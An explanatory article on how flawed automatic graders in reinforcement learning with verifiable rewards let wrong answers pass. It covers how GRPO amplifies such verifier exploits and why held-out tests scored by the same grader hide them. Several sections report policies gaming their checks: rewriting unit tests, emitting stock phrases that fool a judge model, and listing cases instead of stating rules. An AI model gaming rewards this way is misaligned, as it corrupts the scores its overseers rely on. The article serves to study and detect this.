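# How rising accuracy scores can hide verifier exploits

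## How automatic graders mark answers, and how wrong answers pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes an answer, a program compares it with a stored solution or runs it against tests, and the result, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, becomes the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR. Much of its appeal is its low cost, since nobody has to label anything by hand.

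Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The grader, often called a verifier or checker, is a program that accepts or rejects each answer. It is ordinary software, or sometimes another language model, and it makes mistakes. The score a developer watches during training is therefore the measured accuracy, the share of answers the grader accepts. The developer would rather know the true accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

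If the grader is lenient on some kinds of problem, measured accuracy can rise because the policy has become better at mathematics, because it has drifted towards wrong answers that pass, or for both reasons on different problems. A verifier exploit is a kind of response that training makes more frequent because the grader wrongly accepts it. What we can conclude from a rising score depends largely on where the grader is lenient and whether training can lead the policy to the wrong answers that pass there.

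### One problem through the training loop

A model might be trained on a simple problem, such as adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 150. The dataset stores the reference answer, 11,325, with the question. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source tool, describes a training loop that starts each step by drawing a batch of problems and sampling a group of responses to each one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the usual algorithm. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, but this example uses four for simplicity.

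| End of the response | Right? | Verdict | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `\boxed{11325}` | yes | accept | 1 |
| `\boxed{11175}` (the policy left out 150) | no | reject | 0 |
| `\boxed{11326}` (a slip in the last digit) | no | accept | 1 |
| "The sum is 11325", with no box | yes | reject | 0 |

The grader first extracts the final answer from an agreed place, in this example inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. If the response has no box, the grader has nothing to compare. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that carry no mathematical meaning, such as stray spaces or two ways of typesetting the same fraction, and compares the result with the reference answer. The comparison in this example copies one of four graders that Xin (2026) audited in *Where the Verifier Fails*. It accepts an answer if the two strings are identical, if the two numbers differ by no more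 than one part in 10,000, or if algebra software can show that the two expressions are equal. The wrong answer 11,326 passes because it differs from the correct answer, 11,325, by only about 0.9 parts in 10,000.

The update compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.5, and makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely. If every response had earned the same reward, the group would have contributed nothing to the update.

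The grader accepted the response ending in 11,326, which is wrong (a false positive), and rejected the unboxed 11,325, which is right (a false negative). The rejection is a nuisance, but it pushes the policy towards boxing its answers, which does no harm. The acceptance pushes the policy towards whatever produced the error. Because the two mistakes cancel, measured accuracy and true accuracy are both 50% in this group, and the total doesn't show that half of the verdicts are wrong.

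### Rules, language models and unit tests

This kind of grader is rule-based, meaning that people decided in advance what counts as the same answer. Small choices in the rules can change scores a great deal. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the grader on its public leaderboard and re-marked all 3,751 models. The old grader expected one exact closing sentence and missed many answers that were worded differently. It also could not read intervals or matrices, and it did not count 0.333333 as equal to 1/3. Under the new grader, a library called Math-Verify, models got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems on average, a rise of 4.66 points, and the scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled, although none of the models had changed. Most of the fixes made the grader accept more answers, and one of them, the allowance for rounding,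 is the same kind of rule as the tolerance that let 11,326 through.

Training software has default rules for comparing answers, which users may not notice. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the ready-made accuracy reward compares the model's answer with the reference answer mathematically if it can parse both, and as normalised text if it cannot. PyTorch's reward parser for MATH, a set of competition problems, checks symbolic equality if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise strips whitespace and compares strings. The same training script can therefore give the same answer different rewards on two machines.

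Rule-based graders struggle with answers whose equivalence depends on the question. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer for an angle was π/4, and the rule-based grader rejected 45°. A language model can handle such cases. It is given the reference answer, the policy's answer and sometimes the question, with an instruction to return 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not. Some of these graders write out their reasoning before the verdict, while others output the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues also built hybrid graders, in which the language model checks only the answers that the rules have rejected. Recall, the share of right answers that the grader accepts, rose by about 3 percentage points, while precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, stayed above 98% on most of their mathematics datasets. The language model in a hybrid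 can accept right answers that the rules rejected, but it can also accept wrong ones, and it cannot reject wrong answers that the rules have accepted.

For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of unit tests. It runs the policy's program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so a program that fails only on untested inputs will pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists other faults, all of them short and easy to write by accident. One code grader counted printed text as if the function had returned it. Another ran only the visible tests, so a program could pass by storing the expected outputs. A mathematics grader took the first number in the response as the final answer.

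### Leniency is often local

A single error rate can hide how unevenly a grader's mistakes fall across problems, as Xin's audit shows. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from common mathematics datasets, and rewrote them in ways that preserve or change the meaning by construction, so no human or model has to judge which verdicts are right. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts across 43 such transformations and four grader configurations.

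Graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that preserved an answer's meaning and fell within the grader's stated scope. Two configurations of one library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures, and adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}` turned an acceptance into a rejection. These percentages show that the mistakes cluster in particular forms of answer. They do not measure lost benchmark points, because real models do not produce the rewrites in the proportions Xin used.

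Wrong answers cluster too. Xin changed whole-number reference answers by one and counted how often each configuration accepted the result. Three of the four rejected every case. The grader with the tolerance of one part in 10,000 behaved like this:

| Size of reference answer | Difference that the tolerance allows | Cases | Off-by-one answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 10 | under 0.001 | 20 | 0% |
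| 10 to 99 | under 0.01 | 134 | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | under 0.1 | 560 | 0% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | under 1 | 367 | 0% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 1 to 10 | 131 | 100% |
| 100,000 and above | 10 or more | 75 | 100% |

The tolerance grows in proportion to the reference answer. For an answer of 5,000 it allows a difference of 0.5, so 5,001 fails. At 10,000 it allows a difference of 1, so 10,001 passes. At 250,000 it allows a difference of 25 either way, so fifty wrong whole numbers pass. Overall, the grader accepts 206 of 1,287 wrong answers (16.0%), but the rate for any single item is either 0% or 100%, depending on the size of its reference answer. A dataset with only small reference answers would not reveal the fault.

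A test that used only right answers would also have missed the problem. This grader accepted every meaning-preserving rewrite of a correct answer on which it returned a verdict, and failed only on inputs it could not process, so its judgement would have looked perfect.

Other graders show the same pattern with different types of answer. Ray replayed 60 wrong mathematics responses through Math-Verify, which accepted exactly the ten that gave the right number somewhere in the prose but never marked it as the final answer. Ray acknowledges that whether these count as errors depends on how strictly the task demands a marked answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a check of another answer grader on constructed cases, including off-by-one integers. The grader made three mistakes, each time accepting an empty answer.

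### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

Whether such a gap matters in training depends on what triggers it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic error. Under random noise, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a grader might reverse one verdict in ten at random. Its error rates stay constant throughout training because nothing the policy writes can affect the chance of a reversal. A systematic error depends on the problem and the response, for instance on whether the answer is close to the reference or contains a certain word. Its rate can change during training because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

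Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable only if the policy produces the trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it. A flaw in the grader that no response ever triggers does no harm.

The tolerance in Xin's audit is systematic, so a policy could plausibly learn to exploit it. Suppose a policy stops working out long multiplications exactly and instead gives estimates correct to five significant figures. If the reference answer is 1,234,567, the estimate is 1,234,600, which is off by 33. The tolerance allows an error of 123, so the grader gives the full reward. Rounding to five figures leaves every whole number below 100,000 unchanged, so measured accuracy on problems with small answers could keep improving for legitimate reasons while the policy gave up exact arithmetic on large ones. This example is hypothetical, since Xin trained no model, and how often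 a real policy would produce such estimates is unknown.

There is some evidence that reward alone can guide a search to a flaw of this kind. Ray wrote deliberately faulty graders and ran a simple search that submitted responses and received only the reward as feedback. In 94 of 100 mathematics trials, the search needed at most two submissions to find a wrong answer that the grader rewarded. However, it drew its responses from a fixed pool of templates, so its task was much easier than that of a language model that has to devise the exploit itself.

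### Which way graders usually err

Graders that use rules to match final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based graders on four mathematics datasets and found a precision of at least 0.99, with recall between 0.78 and 0.95. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall dropped to between 0.35 and 0.58. Recall also fell as the models writing the answers became stronger. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

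A precision of 0.99 does not rule out verifier exploits, because it is an average over the responses that the models happened to give. Few of those responses are likely to be near misses on very large numbers. If training makes a rare kind of response common, the average no longer applies.

Language-model graders accept wrong answers more often than rule-based graders do. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based grader. Some accepted responses don't attempt the problem at all. Responses that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase passed 80.6% of the time on average with Llama-3-70B as the grader, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% with GPT-4o. These models are old, but the survey also notes that larger graders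 were not reliably safer, and models being trained have found such triggers on their own.

Unit tests also tend to accept wrong programs, because they check only part of what a program should do. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the share of problems that models solved fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software, an attacker who could try repeatedly found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

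A grader's type is only a rough guide to whether it will be too lenient or too strict, because there are large exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Of the tests a language model wrote to close gaps in existing suites, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct patch. A rule-based grader can also be lenient if it checks a by-product of a right answer instead of the answer itself. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what the grader checks and who built it.

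Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of responses, but a grader used in training marks a policy's responses as they keep changing. The share of wrong answers that one grader caught without a reference answer fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing them got stronger. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed responses therefore understate how often a policy will produce wrong answers that pass, but they found no study that measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

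## How a measured gain divides into real gains and accepted wrong answers

Suppose a policy answers every item on a test once and gets a share A of them right. The grader rejects a share r of the right answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Measured accuracy, M, consists of the right answers that the grader did not reject, (1 − r)A, and the wrong answers that it let through, f(1 − A):

M = (1 − r)A + f(1 − A)

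For the four responses to the sum from 1 to 150, A, r and f were all 0.5, so M was 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

M rises if A or f rises, or if r falls. A fall in r does not require a better grader. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to append `\boxed{}` to their responses, which Math-Verify then accepted. The rows below all have the same starting point and the same final score.

| What changes | A | f | r | M |
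| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 60% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| The policy solves more items | 72% | 5% | 20% | 59% |
| More of the wrong answers pass | 60% | 27.5% | 20% | 59% |
| Fewer of the right answers fail | 60% | 5% | 5% | 59% |
| The policy gets worse, but both error rates move in its favour | 50% | 23% | 5% | 59% |

A developer who sees only the rise from 50% to 59% cannot tell which row describes the training run, because the rise gives one equation with three unknowns.

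Multiplying out the formula gives M = f + (1 − f − r)A, so if the error rates stay constant, each point of true accuracy adds 1 − f − r points to the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader with f = 30% and r = 10%. With this grader, a real gain of ten points raises the score by six. The score is too high when true accuracy is below f/(f + r), which is 75% in this example, and too low when it is above that. A lenient grader with fixed error rates therefore makes a weak policy look better than it is but understates how much the policy improves. The score can exaggerate a gain only if the error rates change during training.

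### An example with 1,000 items

In this example, a test has 1,000 items and the grader never rejects a right answer, so r = 0. The grader makes no mistakes on 800 ordinary items. On the other 200, it also accepts some wrong answers.

| Items | Right, before training | Right, after | Accepted wrong, before | Accepted wrong, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 ordinary | 450 | 560 | 0 | 0 |
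| 200 lenient | 50 | 40 | 10 | 120 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 10 | 120 |

Measured accuracy rises from 51.0% to 72.0%, and true accuracy rises from 50.0% to 60.0%. In general, the measured gain equals the true gain, plus the growth in accepted wrong answers as a share of the test, minus the growth in rejected right answers. Here, the 21-point gain consists of 10 points of real improvement and 11 points of more accepted wrong answers.

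The policy's accuracy on the ordinary items really does improve, from 56.3% to 70.0%. On the lenient items, its true accuracy falls from 25% to 20% while its measured score rises from 30% to 80%. Breaking the score down by item type with the same grader would mislead the developer even more, because the lenient items would show the largest gain.

The rate f rises from 2% (10 of 500 wrong answers) to 30% (120 of 400). Part of such a rise can happen without any exploit, because as the policy learns to solve ordinary items, a larger share of its remaining wrong answers falls on lenient ones. That effect is small here. Wrong answers drop from 350 to 240 on ordinary items and rise from 150 to 160 on lenient items. If the grader had still accepted one in fifteen of the wrong answers on lenient items, f would have reached only about 2.7%. Nearly all of the rise comes from the policy giving more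 wrong answers of the kind the grader accepts, so the grader now accepts 75% of wrong answers on lenient items.

### Correcting the score for known error rates

If f and r are known, the formula can be solved for true accuracy:

A = (M − f) / (1 − f − r)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results is a bad estimate of prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. A positive result corresponds to an accepted answer, and prevalence to true accuracy. The correction fails when f + r = 1, because the test is then as likely to flag a healthy person as a sick one, so its results carry no information about prevalence.

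*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 rapid tests, 12 (5.3%) were positive. An earlier validation study estimated the test's sensitivity (1 − r) at 94.1% and its specificity (1 − f) at 96.9%, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from f, which the validation study measured on 32 people without HIV.

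Researchers have since applied the correction to language models that act as graders. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the human votes. Over 100 such splits, the judge's raw win rates were noticeably off for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same method to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction depends on these rates holding across all 65,704 pairs.

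That assumption is the weak point when the correction is used on a training run. Lee and colleagues show that true accuracy may differ between the labelled sample and the test without biasing the result, so the change in accuracy that training is supposed to produce is not itself a problem. However, the correction still requires f and r to stay the same.

In the 1,000-item example they do not. Before training, the correction with f = 2% turns the measured 51.0% into exactly 50.0%, the true value, so a developer who checks the method at that point will find that it works perfectly. After training, the same f gives (0.72 − 0.02)/0.98 = 71.4%. With the current f of 30%, the answer is (0.72 − 0.30)/0.70 = 60.0%, which is right. The outdated rate removes only 0.6 of the 12 points of inflation. In general, if r is right but f is out of date, the corrected accuracy is off by

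(current f − old f)(1 − A) / (1 − old f − r)

which here is 0.28 × 0.4/0.98, or 11.4 points.

The 71.4% figure doesn't look suspicious either. Edwards and colleagues note that wrong error rates are sometimes detectable because they produce a prevalence below 0% or above 100%. With f = 2% and r = 0, this happens only if measured accuracy is below 2%.

Correcting scores with borrowed error rates can do more harm than leaving them uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Both judges were far better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers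 than in Gemma's, and the correction magnified this difference because it divides by 1 − f − r, which was small. On mathematics, the judges' reliability did not clearly differ between the models, but the shared correction still turned Gemma's 0.3-point lead into a deficit of 8.9 or 5.7 points, depending on the judge. The same problem can arise between two checkpoints from one training run, because training may have changed the model's wrong answers.

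The remedy is to measure the error rates again, which Gupta and Joshi recommend doing on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This requires a sample of current answers marked by a more reliable method, and the same sample also gives a direct estimate of true accuracy. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if it gives a more precise estimate than the sample alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and the human labels alone did better for all seven. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction did better.

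### Why exploits gather on hard items

The example put all the accepted wrong answers on items where the policy began with an accuracy of only 25%. The way GRPO turns rewards into updates gives a reason to expect this pattern. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from a response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the response's probability.

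In a group of eight with a single accepted response, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The accepted response gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65. In general, if the grader accepts k out of G responses, each accepted one gets √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one gets −√(k/(G − k)).

| Accepted out of eight | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
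| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A lone accepted response therefore gets seven times the weight of each response in a group where seven pass. The division by the standard deviation is not responsible for this. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves the division out, gives +0.875 and +0.125, and the ratio is still seven. (Software that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight gives +2.47 and +0.35.)

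The total upward push on a group's accepted responses is no greater on hard items than on easy ones, but a larger share of it can go to wrong answers. The total is 2.65 whether one of the eight responses passes or seven do, and it is largest when four pass. Suppose that on an easy item the policy gives a right answer 70% of the time and a wrong answer that passes 2% of the time. Only one accepted response in 36 is then wrong, and because five or six of the eight responses usually pass, that wrong response gets an advantage of roughly +0.6. On a hard item where 1% of responses are right and 2% are wrong but accepted, two out of three accepted responses are wrong. About four groups in five contain no accepted response and teach the policy nothing. In the rest, the accepted response is usually alone and gets the full +2.65, so the policy learns about this item mostly from wrong answers.

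Hard items also leave more room for exploits, because a policy that is nearly always wrong gives the grader more wrong answers to mark, and more varied ones.

When a right answer and an accepted wrong one are in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the update makes both more likely. If the wrong one is easier to produce, the policy will tend to drift towards it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this in a coding environment where the policy could rewrite the tests that marked it. The policy began rewriting tests when it could not earn enough reward by solving the problems, because rewriting was an easier way to earn the same reward.

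Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that in an idealised version of GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of earning a reward of 1 settles above that of the reference model, the model from which training starts. Gupta and Joshi point out that the result holds for any 0-or-1 reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

The best evidence on where exploits occur comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary grader checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. To catch these shortcuts, they renamed the trains and checked each answer again, since only a general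 rule would still work. Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. For GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort, 70% of the shortcuts fell in the hardest quarter.

The argument about advantages would lead us to expect this distribution, but the distribution supports that argument only indirectly. The counts come from finished models, and a model that has learned to take shortcuts anywhere may take them more often on hard puzzles because it can solve fewer of those without them.

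### Random errors and the sign of 1 − f − r

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training with a faulty grader, assuming that the grader's mistakes are random, with fixed rates f and r. A right answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference, 1 − f − r, also appears in the Rogan–Gladen correction and is known in statistics as Youden's index, J.

Under GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. From this, Rad and colleagues derive how true accuracy on a problem changes over time. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the speed is

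η × (J/σ) × A²(1 − A)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything in this expression except J is positive as long as accuracy is strictly between 0% and 100%, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. A noisier grader with a positive J slows learning down without changing where it ends, and at J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps.

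To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems in groups of eight, and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts with fixed probabilities. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives the average of five runs for each setting.

| J | f | r | Validation accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
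| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The claim about the final result is less certain, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier ones were still well behind. The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, which suggests that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite other experiments with mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

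The assumption of randomness fails for verifier exploits. Under random noise, the policy gains nothing by switching from one kind of wrong answer to another. But a wrong answer that triggers a flaw in the verifier passes every time or nearly every time, while other wrong answers fail. The average pass rate over all wrong answers, f, can be low even when one kind of wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one.

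In the 1,000-item example, J on the lenient items falls from 0.93 before training to 0.25 afterwards. Because J is positive both times, the theory predicts that accuracy rises, but accuracy falls from 25% to 20%. For any grader with r = 0, J equals 1 − f, which is never negative, so the theory would not predict a collapse however lenient the grader is.

The equations in *Rate or Fate?* can describe an exploit if we sort responses by whether they pass instead of whether they are right. Rad and colleagues do not do this, but it is valid because the equations depend only on rewards. If 5% of responses to a problem are right, 60% are wrong but always pass, and 35% are wrong and fail, then f is 63% and J is 0.37. Under the equations, the share of right answers then falls, even though each right answer gets a positive advantage. The policy samples the exploit twelve times as often as a right answer,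 so it reinforces the exploit far more. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the exploit grows at the expense of both other kinds of response.

Rad and colleagues find that when several kinds of response earn full reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. They derived this for different correct solutions to the same problem. Applied to exploits, it means that the policy should settle on the right method for items it can already solve fairly often, and on the exploit for items where right answers are rarer than wrong ones that pass. If the policy never produces a right answer to begin with, this kind of training cannot create one and can only make the exploit more common.

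Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, but they kept the rates fixed in their experiments and left rates that shift with the policy to future work. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet developed a corresponding theory for exploitable errors under GRPO. Egashira and colleagues saw f climb to nearly 100% in some training runs, and they conclude that neither the initial error rates nor J predicts how training will turn out.

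A small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates the same point with numbers that can be put into the formula. At the start, the grader accepted 69.5% of the model's test responses, but only 30.5% were correct. The reported figures imply that it accepted essentially every correct response, so f was about 56% and J about 0.44, well within the range where the random-noise theory predicts learning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

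## Why a held-out test does not help when it uses the training grader

A held-out test consists of problems that the policy never trains on. Developers use one to check whether what the policy has learned carries over to new problems, since memorisation can raise a training score. If the training grader also marks the held-out test, the test cannot show whether those marks are correct.

The distance between the training score and the truth has two parts:

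training score − true accuracy on new problems = (training score − test score) + (test score − true accuracy on new problems)

Suppose the policy in the 1,000-item example, which scored 72% on the test with a true accuracy of 60%, scored 74% on its training problems. The developer sees a gap of two points and concludes, correctly, that the policy has memorised very little. But the test score is still 12 points above the true accuracy, and comparing two scores from the same grader can't reveal that error. A test with 10,000 items wouldn't reveal it either. It would shrink the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.4, making the developer more confident in the 72%.

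### Which exploits carry over to new problems

An exploit that depends only on the form of the response works on any problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the grader was a language model that tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning. By the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". That phrase does not depend on the question, so it should work equally well on new problems, and a held-out test with this grader would count it as a success.

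An exploit that depends on one problem's faulty reference answer does not work on other problems. For example, a dataset might give the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 150 as 11,175 because whoever prepared it left out the 150. A policy that is rewarded for 11,175 often enough may learn to give that number whenever it sees this question. The number is useless for the sum from 1 to 200, so the training score rises but the test score does not, and the gap between them reveals the exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case in programming, where weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20.

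Many exploits probably fall in between and work on one type of problem. The tolerance that Xin found would reward a policy for rounding large answers to five significant figures. If the developer splits one dataset at random into training and test problems, large answers are about equally common in both, so the test score is inflated almost as much as the training score. If the test is AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rounding to five figures changes none of the answers. The AIME score is free of this inflation, but it doesn't reveal that the policy has stopped doing exact arithmetic on large numbers.

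### What training libraries do by default

In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, a held-out test uses the training grader unless the developer arranges otherwise. Hugging Face's manual for the GRPO trainer lists an argument for the reward functions and another for an evaluation dataset, but none for an evaluation grader. The trainer logs the same reward metrics during training and evaluation, so the training grader also scores any held-out problems. An easy workaround is to add a second grader with a weight of zero. The trainer accepts several reward functions, sums their results using weights the developer chooses, and logs each function's average separately, so the second grader's average should appear in the logs without influencing the policy.

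The open-source library verl has supported a separate grader, but its examples do not use one. The *Quickstart* trains a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and uses the dataset's test split for validation. A rule extracts the number after four # signs and gives a reward of 1 if that number is correct. Every ten steps, the library computes a test score, which the guide calls the key metric.

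According to verl's *Trainer Interface* (2025), the trainer takes one function for computing rewards during training and another for validation. The sample code in verl's *PPO Example Architecture* uses the same reward manager for both, changing only how many responses are set aside for inspection. According to a comment in the code, validation always uses a function rather than a learned reward model. Validation would therefore use a different grader if the run trained on a learned reward model, but the same grader if it trained on rule-based rewards, as is usual in RLVR.

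Writing a custom grader doesn't separate training from validation either. Barroyer's *Source code for verl.trainer.ppo.reward* (2025) loads the scoring function from a single setting, so every reward manager built from the same configuration gets the same function. The newer default is similar. Ding's *Reward Loop*, last updated in February 2026, describes one configured reward function and no separate one for validation. Wu's *How to Extend verl*, from June 2026, explains that training and validation prompts go through the same interface, which also receives access to the workers that compute rewards. Developers could add a second grader through the custom code that verl lets them run at the start and end of validation. They could also use verl's *main_eval.py*, a script that grades a file of saved responses, but it reads a setting with the same name as the one for training, so a developer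 who copies the training configuration will also copy the training grader.

Open-instruct is the Allen Institute for AI's training code. Its developers have written an integration that launches jobs in a separate evaluation tool, olmo-eval, at checkpoints and at the end of training. This makes it easier to use another grader, but separate tools can still extract and compare answers by the same rules.

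### A small experiment on GSM8K

A 2026 experiment compared several graders in one small training setup. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight responses per problem, and tested it on 50 other problems every 20 steps. The experimenter prompted the model to reason step by step and put its final answer between answer tags. Each configuration used one random seed.

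Three simple graders were used in turn to assign the reward. The lenient grader accepts a response if the right number appears anywhere in it, including in the working. The last-number grader checks only the final number in the response, and the strict grader checks only the number between the tags. To measure the graders' reliability, the experimenter had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in 500 responses. On a separate sample of 50, Claude agreed with the experimenter's own labels 48 times, and the experimenter had mislabeled the other two.

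| Grader | Precision | Recall | Wrong responses accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 57 of 360 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 5 of 360 |
| Strict tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 2 of 360 |

Of the 500 responses, 140 (28.0%) were right. The lenient grader accepted 192 (38.4%) and the strict grader accepted 46 (9.2%), so the lenient score was about four times the strict score for the same responses.

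The next table shows scores on held-out problems before and after 100 steps of training. Claude served as a separate judge only in the second round of runs. The run that rewarded tags alone has a slightly different starting score because it used different hardware.

| What earned the reward | Score by the training grader | Last-number accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer tags, whatever the answer | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 | – |
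| Lenient, first run | 0.377 → 0.498 | 0.258 → 0.335 | – |
| Lenient, second run | – | 0.265 → 0.343 | 0.460 → 0.460 |
| Last number | 0.265 → 0.325 | 0.265 → 0.325 | 0.460 → 0.320 |
| Strict tag | 0.100 → 0.270 | 0.265 → 0.282 | 0.460 → 0.480 |

The clearest result comes from the run that rewarded only the tags. A developer who validated this run with its own reward would have seen a perfect score on new problems, although the policy had almost stopped answering them correctly. This is an extreme case, since a check for tags obviously does not test mathematics, but both scores come from the same kind of output and the gap is far too large to be noise.

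The strict run is closer to what could happen in practice. Its score nearly tripled on held-out problems while last-number accuracy rose by less than two points. Over the same period, the share of responses with tags grew from 41.7% to 89.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from right answers that the grader had previously rejected for lack of tags. The policy learned to follow the requested format, which is useful, but the score made this look like progress in arithmetic.

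In the first lenient run, both scores rose, but the lenient score rose more than expected from the rise in last-number accuracy. If the audited error rates had stayed the same, the rise in last-number accuracy would correspond to a true gain of about 8.6 points, which would have raised the lenient score by 6.9 points, but it rose by 12.1. Perhaps training led more responses to include the right number but end with a different one. With only 50 test problems and one seed, the roughly five-point gap could also be chance.

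When last-number extraction determined the reward, its own score rose by 6 points and the judge's fell by 14. The judge's results are less dramatic than they look, because it graded 50 greedy outputs, for which the model always picks the most probable next token, while all the other scores come from sampled outputs. Even before training, last-number accuracy was around 0.44 on greedy outputs and 0.265 on sampled ones. The disagreement therefore reflects differences in both the grader and the way answers were generated.

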